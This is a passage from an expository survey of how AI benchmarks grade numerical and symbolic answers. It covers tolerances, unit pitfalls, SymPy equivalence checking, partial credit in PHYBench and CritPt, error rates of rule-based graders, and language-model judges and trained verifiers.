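The answer key gives 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. The difference probably comes from the constants. Rounding h, c and k to four figures gives 2.10, mainly because k goes from 1.380649 to 1.381 × 10⁻²³. This raises k by only 0.025%, but the exponent multiplies that change by about 38. The exponent magnifies small changes in temperature too. Many people take room temperature as 298.15 kelvin, which is 0.05% higher than 298 and raises the ratio by about 1.9%.

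| Inputs | Ratio (× 10⁻¹⁶) | Difference from key | At 0.5% | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 298 K, full constants | 2.08 | −1.0% | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| 298.15 K, full constants | 2.12 | +1.0% | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| 298 K, constants to four figures | 2.10 | −0.1% | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 298 K, constants to three figures | 1.94 | −7.4% | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

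A tolerance of 0.5% rejects the most exact answer and accepts a less exact one. A tolerance of 1% narrowly accepts both. The last row is the most awkward, because a student who uses h = 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴, c = 3.00 × 10⁸ and k = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ has understood the physics but fails even at 5%.

In the satellite question, by contrast, the period depends on the radius to the power 1.5, so an error of 0.05% in the radius changes the answer by only 0.075%, and a tolerance of 0.5% would be generous. A fair tolerance therefore depends on the problem, and a benchmark that applies the same one to every problem will be too strict on some and too lenient on others.

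*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of calculations for radiation treatment and medical imaging, sets a tolerance for each type of problem. For 300 versions of a problem, Nusrat repeatedly changed the decimal inputs by random amounts of up to 0.05% and recorded the largest change in each answer. The tolerance had to cover 99% of these changes plus the rounding of the final answer. This method gave a tolerance of 1% for most problem types and 0.5% for the calibration of a treatment beam. Nusrat widened the tolerance for one type from 1% to 2% because the solver also has to round some distances during the calculation.

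For the Planck problem, a 0.05% change in temperature alone would raise the tolerance above 2%, and the next value on Nusrat's list is 5%. But the procedure leaves whole numbers unchanged, so it would not detect this sensitivity if the question gave the temperature as 298 rather than 298.0.

Another approach is to have people who know the calculation set the tolerance. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), where agents try to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, the papers' authors supply tolerances that allow for random sampling and numerical differences between equally correct programs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compares its answer key with results from separate engineering software. The two differed by more than 1% in only two cases, both loads at which a structure buckles. These loads are very sensitive to small imperfections, and the benchmark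 gives them a 3% tolerance.

### Units, percentages and powers of ten

Converting seconds to minutes multiplies the answer and the reference by the same factor, so the relative error stays the same. Software can convert units reliably. In Nusrat's tests, the grader accepted the right value in an equivalent unit in all 7,334 cases and rejected it in an incompatible unit in all 8,234. It also treats grays and sieverts as different quantities, although both are joules per kilogram, because a sievert accounts for how harmful the radiation is.

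A percentage tolerance is harder to apply to temperatures in Celsius because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Five per cent of 25 °C is 1.25 degrees, but 5% of the same temperature in kelvin is about 15 degrees. Logarithmic scales have a similar problem. If the correct answer is a pH of 7.00, a 5% tolerance accepts 6.65, which has more than twice the hydrogen ion concentration.

Radio engineers measure power on a logarithmic scale, where 30 dBm means one watt and 30 dB means a ratio of 1,000. Tong and colleagues give no credit to an answer that confuses the two units, even when its number matches the key. They also give no credit when the exponents of the answer and the key differ by one or more. If that second rule is taken literally, an answer of 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ would score zero when the key is 1.00 × 10⁻³, a difference of 0.1%.

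Percentages can be ambiguous. A model may write a yield of 12% as 0.12, which is a hundred times too small if the key stores 12. "Within 5%" of 12% could mean 11.4% to 12.6%, or 7% to 17% if read as percentage points. The strictness of a relative tolerance also depends on which quantity the question asks for. If a sample is 99.5% pure, a grader with a 5% relative tolerance accepts purities from about 94.5% to 104.5%, including impossible values above 100%. If the question asks for the impurity instead, the grader accepts only 0.475% to 0.525%.

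SciBench stores the power of ten with the unit, which hides a larger kind of error. Wang and colleagues print a GPT-4 solution to the Planck problem in which the model calculates a ratio of about 4.39, which would mean that an object at room temperature gives off more blue light than red. But the model gives its final answer as 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶, most likely because the question had supplied the 10⁻¹⁶ as part of the unit. The grader still marks it wrong, because 4.39 is not close to the stored answer of 2.10. However, an error of sixteen powers of ten looks like an error of a factor of two, and the grader would have accepted a calculated ratio of 2.1.

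### How often a wrong answer passes

When the question supplies the power of ten, the model only has to find a number between 1 and 10, so a wrong answer is more likely to land near the right one by chance. If wrong answers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10, a 5% tolerance would accept roughly 4.3% of them, because the range from 0.95r to 1.05r around the right answer r takes up log₁₀(1.05/0.95) of the scale. A 1% tolerance would accept about 0.9%. If wrong answers were spread over ten powers of ten instead, these shares would be a tenth as large.

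With a 5% tolerance, accidental matches would add about 2.6 points to the score of a model that truly solves 40% of the problems, but only 0.4 points to that of a model that solves 90%.

The sizes of real mistakes aren't evenly distributed, however. Many mistakes change the answer by a factor of two or π and almost never pass. Others are small, such as confusing atmospheres with bars, which changes a result by 1.3% and always passes under a 5% tolerance. Nusrat listed 97 mistakes that a medical physicist could make, such as leaving out a correction, and calculated the wrong answers they produce. When a mistake typically changed the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the grader rejected it in 71% to 100% of cases. When the typical change was smaller than the tolerance, the grader rejected it in at most 48% of cases. For the hardest beam calibrations, the grader accepted every answer that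 left out either of two small corrections to the detector reading.

These small mistakes can matter a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a correction for distance in 19 of 20 calculations of how long to run a treatment beam. The omission raises the result by 3.0% to 6.5%, depending on the beam's energy. Nusrat's tolerance of 1% exposed the error, but at 5% some of the 19 answers would have passed despite containing the same mistake as the rest.

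A model can also pass without calculating anything if the correct answers are all similar. Nusrat looked for the single number that would match the most answers of each type. That number passed at most 8% of the time for nearly all types, but 29% of the time for the hardest beam calibrations, even though they had the strictest tolerance in the benchmark. The rate was higher there because the output of a treatment beam doesn't vary much from one machine to another.

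### Answers with several parts

Many scientific questions ask for more than one number. If a model gets each part right with probability p, and the parts are independent, it gets all k parts right with probability pᵏ. With six parts at 90% each, that is 53%.

The parts are rarely independent. In one task by Tong and colleagues, the agent has to predict where a phone user will be, look up the signal quality there, and then work out the bandwidth and the data rate. A wrong position will probably make the later values wrong too, so the parts tend to be right or wrong together. The chance of full credit is therefore higher than the product of the chances of getting each part right, but no higher than the chance of getting the hardest part right.

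The grader's mistakes also add up. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct values, independently, then on a question that requires ten values it will fail about 18% of the responses that get all ten right. A tolerance that seems reasonable for a single number can therefore be too strict for a long list.

*ReplicationBench* gives credit for a task only if every value is within its tolerance. *SleuthBench* gives some answers a "partial" grade, such as one that names the right column of a table but gives a value outside the tolerance. Partial grades don't count towards accuracy. Tong and colleagues instead give each part a weight. In the phone-user task, bandwidth counts for 25% and position for 15%. They chose the weights by engineering judgement, so an agent's score partly reflects their view of which errors matter most.

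Xie and colleagues split problems with several answers into separate questions. They also tried asking for the sum of the answers, so the grader had only one number to check. But errors can cancel in a sum. If the correct values are 3 and 5, a model that finds 4 and 4 still gets 8.

### How the choice of tolerance affects scores and rankings

Xie and colleagues scored 24 models at different relative tolerances, and the scores changed greatly. Grok-3 rose from about 38% at the strictest tolerance to 68% at the loosest, and Llama-3.3-70B rose from about 17% to 43%. The order of the models stayed fairly stable. A score from this benchmark therefore means little unless the tolerance is stated, but the scores can still show which of two models is much better.

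Two studies from 2026 found smaller effects. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* multiplies all its tolerances by factors from 0.25 to 10. Raising the tolerances to as much as five times their original values did not change the models' ranking, and no model gained more than four items. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* reports 96 attempts by agents to analyse data on animal behaviour. Doubling the tolerance left 92% of the pass or fail verdicts unchanged, and halving it left 88% unchanged. The changes were uneven, however, and on one task all three of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts passed at the original tolerance and failed when it was halved.

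Changing the tolerance can change the rankings when systems make different kinds of errors. Tong and colleagues compared a strict tolerance of 0.1% with a graded scheme that gives full credit within 1%, 90% of the credit within 5% and 70% within 10%. GPT-4o's score rose from 51.82% under the strict rule to 68.00% under the graded one. The score of an agent with calculation tools rose only from 79.05% to 84.64%, since most of its correct answers were already precise. ADAS, another automated system, was just ahead of GPT-4o under the strict rule, with 52.07%, but well behind it under the graded one, with 62.32%. The paper's table of ranks puts GPT-4o ahead of ADAS under both rules, which contradicts the strict scores.

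In all these cases a program applies the tolerance, so loosening it can never lower a score. With a language model as judge, it can. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, had a small language model grade answers about Indian financial regulation under three sets of instructions, which differed only in whether they allowed no rounding, rounding within 0.1% or rounding within 1%. Eleven of the twelve models being graded scored lower with the 1% allowance than with none, and seven moved by four or more ranks across the three versions. The change in wording must therefore have affected the judge's verdicts in some way other than loosening the tolerance.

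Tests of judges may not reveal this weakness. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a trained verifier, excluded from its test set any numerical answers whose acceptable error was unclear. This makes the test's labels more reliable, but a high score on it doesn't show how a verifier will treat an answer of 2.08 when the answer key has 2.10.

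## Deciding whether two formulas are the same

SciBench keeps only problems with numerical answers, but the answer to many physics and mathematics problems is a formula. A numerical tolerance alone isn't enough to decide whether two formulas match, because they have to agree for every allowed value of their variables. The usual method is to subtract one formula from the other and have a computer algebra program check whether the result is zero.

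### From typed answer to expression tree

Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) describe a typical routine in *Putnam-AXIOM*, a benchmark of 522 problems from the Putnam, a yearly mathematics competition for undergraduates in North America. The model writes its final answer in LaTeX, the typesetting language most mathematicians use, and puts it in a box. The software extracts the contents of the box, expands shorthand (`\frac12` becomes `\frac{1}{2}`), removes extra spaces and thousands separators, and deletes words such as "degrees" and "dollars".

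LaTeX records how a formula looks, so a parser has to infer its mathematical meaning. SymPy, a free Python algebra library, converts the LaTeX into an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers or variables at the ends. For the orbital period 2π√(r³/GM), the top node multiplies 2, π and a square root, and the node below the square root divides r³ by GM.

The program does the same with the reference answer, subtracts one expression from the other, and calls a SymPy function that tries many algebraic rewrites to simplify the difference. If the difference simplifies to zero, the program marks the answer correct. This method can match expressions that text clean-up alone would miss, such as √2 × √8 and 4, or sin²θ + cos²θ and 1.

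If either formula fails to parse, or the comparison takes more than five seconds, the routine marks the answer wrong. This keeps one awkward formula from holding up the whole evaluation. But it also counts undecided comparisons against the model, so we should expect far more false rejections than false acceptances.

Parsing causes some of these rejections. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The answer key has C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four things from n. The model gave the equivalent formula n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, and the grader rejected it. A parser that doesn't know the notation will probably read C_n^4 as a variable called C_n, raised to the fourth power. In another of the paper's examples, the key has π/4 and the model answered 45°. Deleting the degree sign makes this worse,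 since 45 and π/4 are different numbers.

Variable names have to match too. If a model writes μ for GM, as astronomers often do, the subtraction leaves an expression containing μ, G and M that the program can't simplify to zero. Benchmark questions therefore need to define every symbol the answer may use.

Some questions don't have a single formula as their answer, so Gulati and colleagues added a final step that produces one to 221 of their problems. For example, one Putnam problem asks which positive integers have a certain property, and the answer is 1 and every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The revised problem asks for the sum of the first k such integers, which is 2k² − 4k + 3. A program can check this formula, but a model that finds the right integers and adds them up wrongly now loses the point.

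### Why the program must know that the radius is positive

Suppose the answer key gives Kepler's third law as 2π√(r³/GM) and the model writes 2πr√(r/GM). A student would move r² out of the square root, where it becomes r, and see that the two are equal. But √(r²) is r only if r isn't negative. For any real number, √(r²) = |r|, the size of r without its sign. If GM is positive, the difference between the formulas is therefore

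2π√(r³/GM) − 2πr√(r/GM) = 2π(|r| − r)√(r/GM).

The formulas agree for a positive radius, because |r| − r is then zero. They can differ for a negative one. With r = −1 and GM = 1, the first formula gives 2πi and the second −2πi, where i is the square root of −1. No orbit has a negative radius, but SymPy allows any variable to be negative or complex unless the programmer rules this out. SymPy therefore correctly does not reduce the difference to zero, and the grader rejects a correct answer.

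*PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 physics problems with formulas as answers, has SymPy assume that every variable is positive. This solves the problem for Kepler's law but can make the grader accept wrong answers. For example, the force between two electric charges is proportional to q₁q₂, and its sign shows whether they attract or repel. If SymPy assumes that both charges are positive, it treats q₁q₂ and |q₁q₂| as the same, and the grader accepts an answer that has lost the sign.

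The assumption that variables are positive is also too weak for some questions. If a problem states that a is greater than b, then √(a² − 2ab + b²) equals a − b, but a program can't confirm this from the positivity assumption alone, because b could be larger. The safest approach is to record each variable's allowed range with the question, though this is more work for the benchmark's makers.

### Why no program can decide every case

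A program can always decide whether two polynomials are equal. It multiplies out the brackets and collects the terms in each, and the polynomials are equal if and only if every coefficient matches. The expanded polynomial is a canonical form, one standard way of writing an expression.

No method can tell, for every pair of formulas, whether the two are the same. McGinness cites Daniel Richardson's 1968 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every expression of a certain kind, whether it is zero everywhere. These expressions are built from a variable, rational numbers, π and the logarithm of 2, using addition, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values.

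The proof connects formulas to equations in whole numbers. Take x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, for which mathematicians found a whole-number solution only in 2019, with numbers 17 digits long. Let P stand for x³ + y³ + z³ − 42. Since sin πx is zero exactly when x is a whole number, the sum

P² + sin²πx + sin²πy + sin²πz

is zero only at a whole-number solution. Richardson showed how to turn a sum of this kind into a function f that drops below zero somewhere if the equation has a solution, and never does otherwise. Then |f| − f is zero everywhere exactly when there is no solution. A program that could always recognise zero could therefore tell whether any such equation has a whole-number solution, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

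The combination |f| − f also appeared with Kepler's law, where the answer was easy because we knew the sign of r. Answers to physics questions rarely contain anything as hard as Richardson's examples. In practice, the problem is SymPy's simplification, which tries a limited set of methods and may stop at a complicated expression that equals zero. The program then can't distinguish this expression from a real difference between the formulas.

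### Testing at random points

A grader can also put the same numbers into both formulas and compare the results. The formulas are different if the results clearly differ at even one allowed point, and probably the same if the results agree at many points. This complements simplification, which proves the formulas equal if it reduces their difference to zero but proves nothing if it doesn't.

A poorly chosen test point can make a wrong formula pass. Suppose a model writes r² where the key has r³. The two are equal when r is 1, so a tester who sets every variable to 1 would accept the wrong answer. If the tester instead draws r at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000, the chance of accepting it is 1 in 1,000.

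The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the chance that a random test mistakes two different polynomials for the same one. If their difference has degree d (the largest sum of exponents in any term), and the tester draws each variable independently and uniformly from a set of s numbers, the chance that the difference comes out as zero is at most d/s. In the example, this bound is 3/1,000, somewhat higher than the true chance. With three independent draws, it falls to 27 in a billion.

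The number of variables doesn't affect the bound, which is useful because multiplying out can be slow. Expanding (a + b + c + d)⁵⁰ gives 23,426 terms, but a computer can evaluate the unexpanded expression at a point almost instantly. Fractions of polynomials are no harder, since the tester can multiply through by the denominators first.

The guarantee holds only for polynomials. The function sin πx is zero at every whole number, so a tester who used only whole numbers would conclude that it is always zero. Random decimals avoid this problem but introduce rounding errors. For example, √2 × √8 − 4 is exactly zero, but ordinary computer arithmetic gives about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the grader needs a numerical tolerance. Some formulas also produce numbers too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, which stops at about 10³⁰⁸. One reference answer in *Putnam-AXIOM* contains ((1 + √5)/2)³⁹⁹⁷, which is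 about 10⁸³⁵, so a grader would need software with more range to evaluate it.

The test points also have to make physical sense. If the tester draws only positive radii, both forms of Kepler's law agree at every point, and the program does not need a separate rule that √(r²) = r.

### CritPt: answers as Python code

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2025) avoids most of the difficulties of reading LaTeX by asking for the final answer as code. More than 50 physicists wrote the benchmark's 71 unpublished problems, which are modelled on small research projects and took over 40 hours of expert work each on average. One problem is public and the other 70 form the test.

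The model first solves the problem in ordinary text and mathematics, then puts its final answer into a Python function, following a template. Separating the steps means the model doesn't have to follow the template while it reasons, but it still loses the point if it makes a mistake copying the answer into code.

The grader runs the function and checks the result according to its type. For a number, the physicist who wrote the problem sets the tolerance. For a formula, the grader uses SymPy's equality test and simplification, with extra routines for problems where these are not enough. If a formula is too complicated for SymPy or has too many equivalent forms, the model's answer is itself a function, which the grader runs on test cases that the physicists chose to cover realistic values and extremes. If an answer has several parts, all of them must be right.

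The public problem shows why expert test cases can be better than arbitrary ones. It asks how reliably a quantum computer prepares a certain state, given the error rate p of a single operation. The answer is 1 minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in p. When p is small, this is close to 1 − (16/25)p², a rough approximation that a model might give instead. Suppose a grader compared the two numerically, with a tolerance of one part in a million. At p = 0.001 they differ by about two parts in a billion, so the approximation would pass. At p = 0.1 the exact formula gives 0.9914 and the approximation gives 0.9936, so the approximation would fail.

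In the original tests, GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy, with 5.7% on its own and 12.6% with a code interpreter and web search. The Decoder, a news site, reported 9.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in an early evaluation by the company Artificial Analysis, which runs the 70 problems without agent software. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 32% by September 2026 and that the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better.

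The low scores may be due more to faults in the benchmark than to the models' ability. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Sous and other researchers had physicists check the questions, reference answers and grading of six physics benchmarks, including CritPt and PHYBench. They corrected or removed faulty questions, which left 54 CritPt problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 51 of these (94.4%) in at least one of four attempts. This is not directly comparable with 32%, because the model had more attempts at a smaller, corrected set, but it makes it unlikely that most of the original failures were due to the difficulty of the physics.

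Zhu and colleagues have since released a revised dataset, CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a hard subset of v2 among the nine tests in the company's current index, so newer CritPt scores may be based on different problems from older ones.

### PHYBench: partial credit for similar formulas

CritPt gives no credit for a formula with one wrong coefficient. Qiu and colleagues considered such grading too crude, since a small slip at the end of a long derivation is different from misunderstanding the problem. PHYBench therefore reports a second score alongside accuracy, based on how many changes would turn the reference formula's expression tree into the model's.

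A change can insert, delete or replace a node. The program finds the smallest number of changes and divides it by the number of nodes in the reference tree. If δ is the result, the score is:

- 100 if δ = 0
- 60 − 100δ if δ is between 0 and 0.6
- 0 if δ is larger.

Removing or inserting a whole branch can count as fewer changes than editing its nodes one at a time, because a missing branch may be a single missing physical effect. A branch of x nodes counts as x or 0.6(x − 5) + 5 changes, whichever is smaller, so leaving out a ten-node term counts as 8 changes.

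For example, if all variables are positive, SymPy writes the formula from Kepler's law, 2π√(r³/GM), as the product of 2, π, r^(3/2), G^(−1/2) and M^(−1/2). This tree has 12 nodes: one for the multiplication, one each for 2 and π, and three for each power (the operation, the base and the exponent). If a model writes 4π instead of 2π, the program has to replace one node, so δ is 1/12 and the score is 60 − 8.3, or 51.7.

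If the model has the right coefficient but writes r^(1/2) instead of r^(3/2), the error also affects one node, so the score is again 51.7. This mistake is much more serious because the result is no longer a time. For the satellite at 7,000 kilometres, the formula gives 0.0008 in standard units, while the correct answer is 5,829 seconds. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats all nodes equally and ignores dimensions, and they suggest adding a check of units. This would catch the wrong exponent but not a wrong sign, even though changing one sign can reverse the direction of a force.

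The credit also depends on the length of the formula. If the answer is mg/2 and the model writes mg/3, one of only four nodes is wrong, and the score is 35. The same kind of mistake in Kepler's law scores 51.7. If SymPy fails to recognise a correct answer as equal to the reference, the model loses at least 40 points, because only an exact match can score above 60.

Qiu and colleagues report that partial credit makes the benchmark 204% more efficient, so that 500 problems are as informative as about 1,500 scored with ordinary accuracy. To calculate this, they divide the uncertainty of each model's score by the score itself. But partial credit raises the scores, which shrinks that ratio even if the models are no easier to tell apart, just as adding 100 points to every score would.

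It is more useful to compare the gap between two models with the uncertainty of that gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were 11.8 points apart in accuracy and 11.6 points apart with partial credit. The uncertainties in the paper imply that partial credit helped as much as adding about 22% more questions for this pair. For two weaker models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, it helped as much as adding about 70% more, because models that rarely get a full answer right have more to gain from partial credit. Both gains are much smaller than a threefold increase in questions.

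### How often rule-based graders are wrong

Developers also use rule-based graders to reward models during training, so Huang and colleagues measured the graders' errors. They tested three graders on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to questions from four mathematics datasets, and later to general science questions. The grader from the training software VERL mostly compares text, while Qwen-Math and Hugging Face's Math-Verify also interpret the LaTeX.

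GPT-4o's labels were used as the reference for which answers were correct. On a sample of 1,000, they agreed closely with the judgments of two people (Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to Scott's π, was 0.93). The table gives each grader's recall, the share of correct answers it accepted.

| Grader | Average of four mathematics sets | Hardest mathematics set | General science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
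| VERL | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 93% | 88% | 47% |

Huang and colleagues summarise the mathematics results as an average recall of 86%, but that figure is for VERL alone. The graders that interpret LaTeX did better, but still rejected about one in eight correct answers on Skywork-OR1, the hardest set.

Precision was above 99% except for Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1 (98.8%) and general science (98%). So an answer that passed was nearly always right, but a rejected one might well be right too. We would expect this from a routine that rejects whatever it can't confirm.

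The science results are the most worrying for this kind of benchmark. The questions cover fields such as physics and finance, and their answers take more varied forms than those in the mathematics sets. If a model answers 80% of such questions correctly and the grader never accepts a wrong answer, then at the recall rates in the table the model would score 28% with VERL, 38% with Math-Verify and 46% with Qwen-Math. Errors in GPT-4o's decisions could shift the recall rates a little, but they are far too rare to explain why Math-Verify rejected half of the correct answers.

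Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Math-Verify accepted an average of 92% of correct answers from two reasoning models, and a larger share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are more complicated and harder to match. The stronger model therefore loses more points to grading errors, which makes its lead look smaller than it is. A correction that assumes the same recall for every model would not fix this.

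*Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) also reports failures in Lighteval and SimpleRL, two widely used frameworks that compare answers symbolically. It proposes using a language model as the judge instead. Other evaluators keep the rule-based comparison and send only the answers it rejects to a language-model judge.

### The same answers under different scoring programs

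*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the choice of scoring program can matter. It uses three programs to score the same responses from two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with eight attempts at each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500.

The first looks for a line beginning "Answer:" near the end of the response and compares the text after some clean-up. The second does the same but looks for a LaTeX box if there is no such line. The third, Math-Verify, finds the answer in its own way and uses SymPy to compare formulas. The table gives percentage scores for both models and for versions of them trained further to give shorter responses.

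| Model | "Answer:" line only | Line or box | Math-Verify |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, shorter responses | 84.97 | 85.70 | 93.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, shorter responses | 84.17 | 84.55 | 91.00 |

For Qwen3-8B, the scores differ by almost 78 points, about 60 of which come from reading the boxed answer. The prompt asked for an "Answer:" line, but Qwen3 had been trained to box its answers and often left the line out. The first program therefore mainly measured whether the model had followed the requested format.

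*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* attributes the remaining 18 points to symbolic comparison, which recognizes equivalent forms such as 2√2 for √8 and 0.5 for 1/2. Some of the gain may come from Math-Verify's different method of extracting answers. But results from the AIME, a competition whose answers are all whole numbers, support the paper's explanation. Whole numbers rarely need symbolic comparison, and switching to Math-Verify added only about one to three points on the AIME.

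Another example is less clearly an improvement. The answer key has (x − 1)² and the model wrote x² − 2x + 1. The two are equal, but if the question asked the model to factorise x² − 2x + 1, the model just repeated the expression it was given. A grader that tests only for equality would accept that answer.

The order of the models changes too. Qwen3-14B is ahead by 16.5 points under the first program, but Qwen3-8B is ahead by 6.4 under the second and 1.8 under the third. The measured effect of training also depends on the program. Training Qwen3-8B for shorter responses appears to raise its score by 66 points under the first program and 7.6 under the second, but to lower it by 3.4 under Math-Verify.

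Format also explains most of that last drop. After training, the model more often wrote just an "Answer:" line, as the prompt had asked, and Math-Verify's default settings miss such lines when the answer is a word, a letter or certain formulas written without LaTeX. A fourth program, which puts the contents of the line in a box and runs Math-Verify again, raised the trained model's score by 3.2 points, to about 96.2%, and the original model's by at most 0.7 points. By this program's scoring, training lowered accuracy by at most about one point.

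## Using a language model to compare an answer with the reference

A symbolic grader can miss a correct formula that is on the wrong line of the response or in notation the parser doesn't support. A language model can usually handle both problems. But its instructions are in ordinary language, which is less exact than code, so the wording of the prompt and the choice of model affect the score, much as tolerances and parsing rules do for a symbolic grader.

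### What a judge's prompt contains

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest have short answers that can often be written in several ways. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the judge is o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025.

The judge receives the question, the tested model's full response and the reference answer. It then fills in four fields in order: the final answer it found in the response, an explanation of whether that answer matches the reference, a yes-or-no verdict, and the confidence the tested model stated. Language models write from beginning to end, so this order makes the judge identify the answer before comparing it with the reference, and compare the two before giving a verdict. The prompt also includes instructions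 not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the reference.

In an example from the benchmark's makers, the key has cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))) and the tested model answered cot(π/n) / (2cot(π/2n)). The judge uses a half-angle identity to show that the two are equal, and accepts the answer. (For n = 6, both are about 0.232.)

The judge should also accept a numerical answer that is within a "small margin of error", but the prompt doesn't give a figure. For the Planck problem in SciBench, one judge might accept 2.08 when the key has 2.10, and another might reject it. Scale Labs warns that a different judge or prompt could change the verdict in borderline cases, and encourages evaluators to publish the judge and prompt they used. It expects the differences to be small, but some gaps between models are small too. In a late-2026 version of the leaderboard, the models in second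 and fourth place are 0.38 points apart, or about ten questions. The leaderboard's margins of error match those expected from the number of questions alone, so they don't account for mistakes by the judge.

Liu and colleagues use a longer prompt for CompassVerifier, their trained verifier, and for the general models they compare it with.

| | Humanity's Last Exam | CompassVerifier |
|---|---|---|
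| What the judge reads | Question, full response, reference | The same |
| Equivalent forms | Accept if there is no meaningful difference | Accept if the meaning is the same |
| Numerical tolerance | "Small margin of error" | Not mentioned |
| Answers with several parts | Not mentioned | Every part must match |
| No usable answer | Wrong | A separate verdict, "invalid" |
| Output | Four fields | One letter or one word |

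The "invalid" verdict covers responses that stop halfway, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. It lets evaluators separate wrong answers from technical failures, such as a hosting company cutting a response short.

The last row of the table reflects a contradiction in CompassVerifier's prompt. The prompt tells the judge to reply with only a single letter, then a few lines later to reply with "correct", "incorrect" or "invalid", so the software that reads the verdict has to accept both. Liu and colleagues also print three other prompts, which tell the judge to reason before deciding. Two accept numbers that match when "rounded appropriately", and the third allows a tolerance of 1%. Only the third would clearly accept an answer of 2.08 to the Planck problem.

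### How much the judge should read

Some evaluators show the judge only the answer and the reference. Huang and colleagues did this with small general models, which tended to overthink when given more text. But the right verdict can depend on the question. Liu and colleagues had experts record why judges went wrong, and grouped the reasons into more than 30 patterns. For example, an answer of −5 can match a reference of 5 if the question asked how far something fell. When the reference lists several answers, the question may require all of them or only one.

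Reading the full response helps the judge when a model changes its answer. If the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the judge should reject the response. However, full responses can be very long. In the test set for *SCI-Verifier*, they average about 2,980 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 25 for the reference answers.

### Changing the prompt and the time to think

A prompt that makes a judge more accurate on one benchmark can make it less accurate on another. *SCI-Verifier* reports results for two prompts on two collections of answers that are hard to judge. Switching prompts raised the accuracy of GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 70.3% to 78.1% on one collection and lowered it from 85.9% to 79.5% on the other. The accuracy of the paper's own 8-billion-parameter model changed by less than one percentage point on both collections. The effects are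 probably smaller on ordinary answers, most of which are easy to judge.

Evaluators also have to decide whether the judge should reason before giving its verdict. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges, each on 64,824 answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems. A judge either answered within 10 tokens or had up to 8,192 to reason first. Of the 13 models that could do both, eight judged mathematics better when they answered at once, and eight judged general reasoning better when they reasoned first. The most accurate judge, Phi-4, gave the correct verdict 89.55% of the time when it answered at once and 87.17% when it reasoned first.

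The largest gain from reasoning is hard to explain. Qwen3-4B's accuracy as a judge rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, where a model has to decide which person or thing a sentence refers to. Laddha and colleagues suggest that these problems need more thought because they depend on common sense, but the judge already had the reference answer and only needed to check whether the response matched it. When it gave a quick verdict, the judge may have been relying partly on its own guess at the answer.

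These accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. The two models whose answers the judges marked had solved 95.45% and 82.49% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right about 89% of the time on that set.

Huang and colleagues found that very long reasoning made judges worse at recognizing correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of thought, accepted only 78% of correct answers to the MATH problems, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, which reasons more briefly, accepted 96%. In *SCI-Verifier*, training a model on short explanations worked well, but training it on complete chains of thought made its output much longer and no more accurate. For scientific answers, a judge probably needs to reason long enough to convert a unit or rearrange a formula, but not much longer.

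Using several judges adds little if they make the same mistakes. When Laddha and colleagues took majority votes among three of the best judges, the most accurate panel scored 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above Phi-4 alone. Letting the judges debate made them less accurate than the best judge in the group working alone.

### Trained verifiers

A small model costs much less to run than a leading general-purpose model, and training can make up for some of its weaknesses. The three best-known verifiers differ mainly in where their training examples come from and whether they reason.

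xVerify learned from verdicts by GPT-4o. It gives its own verdict in a single token, without an explanation, which makes it very cheap.

For CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. Three versions of Qwen2.5 judged each response, and the team discarded those on which all three agreed as too easy to be useful. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest with several prompts. Responses that received the same verdict from every prompt went into the training set, and the others could go to human annotators. The team added about 18,000 examples with formulas rewritten in equivalent forms and 24,000 based on mistakes that experts had recorded.

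*SCI-Verifier* is trained to reason, first by imitating short explanations from larger models, then through rewards for correct verdicts and penalties for writing too much.

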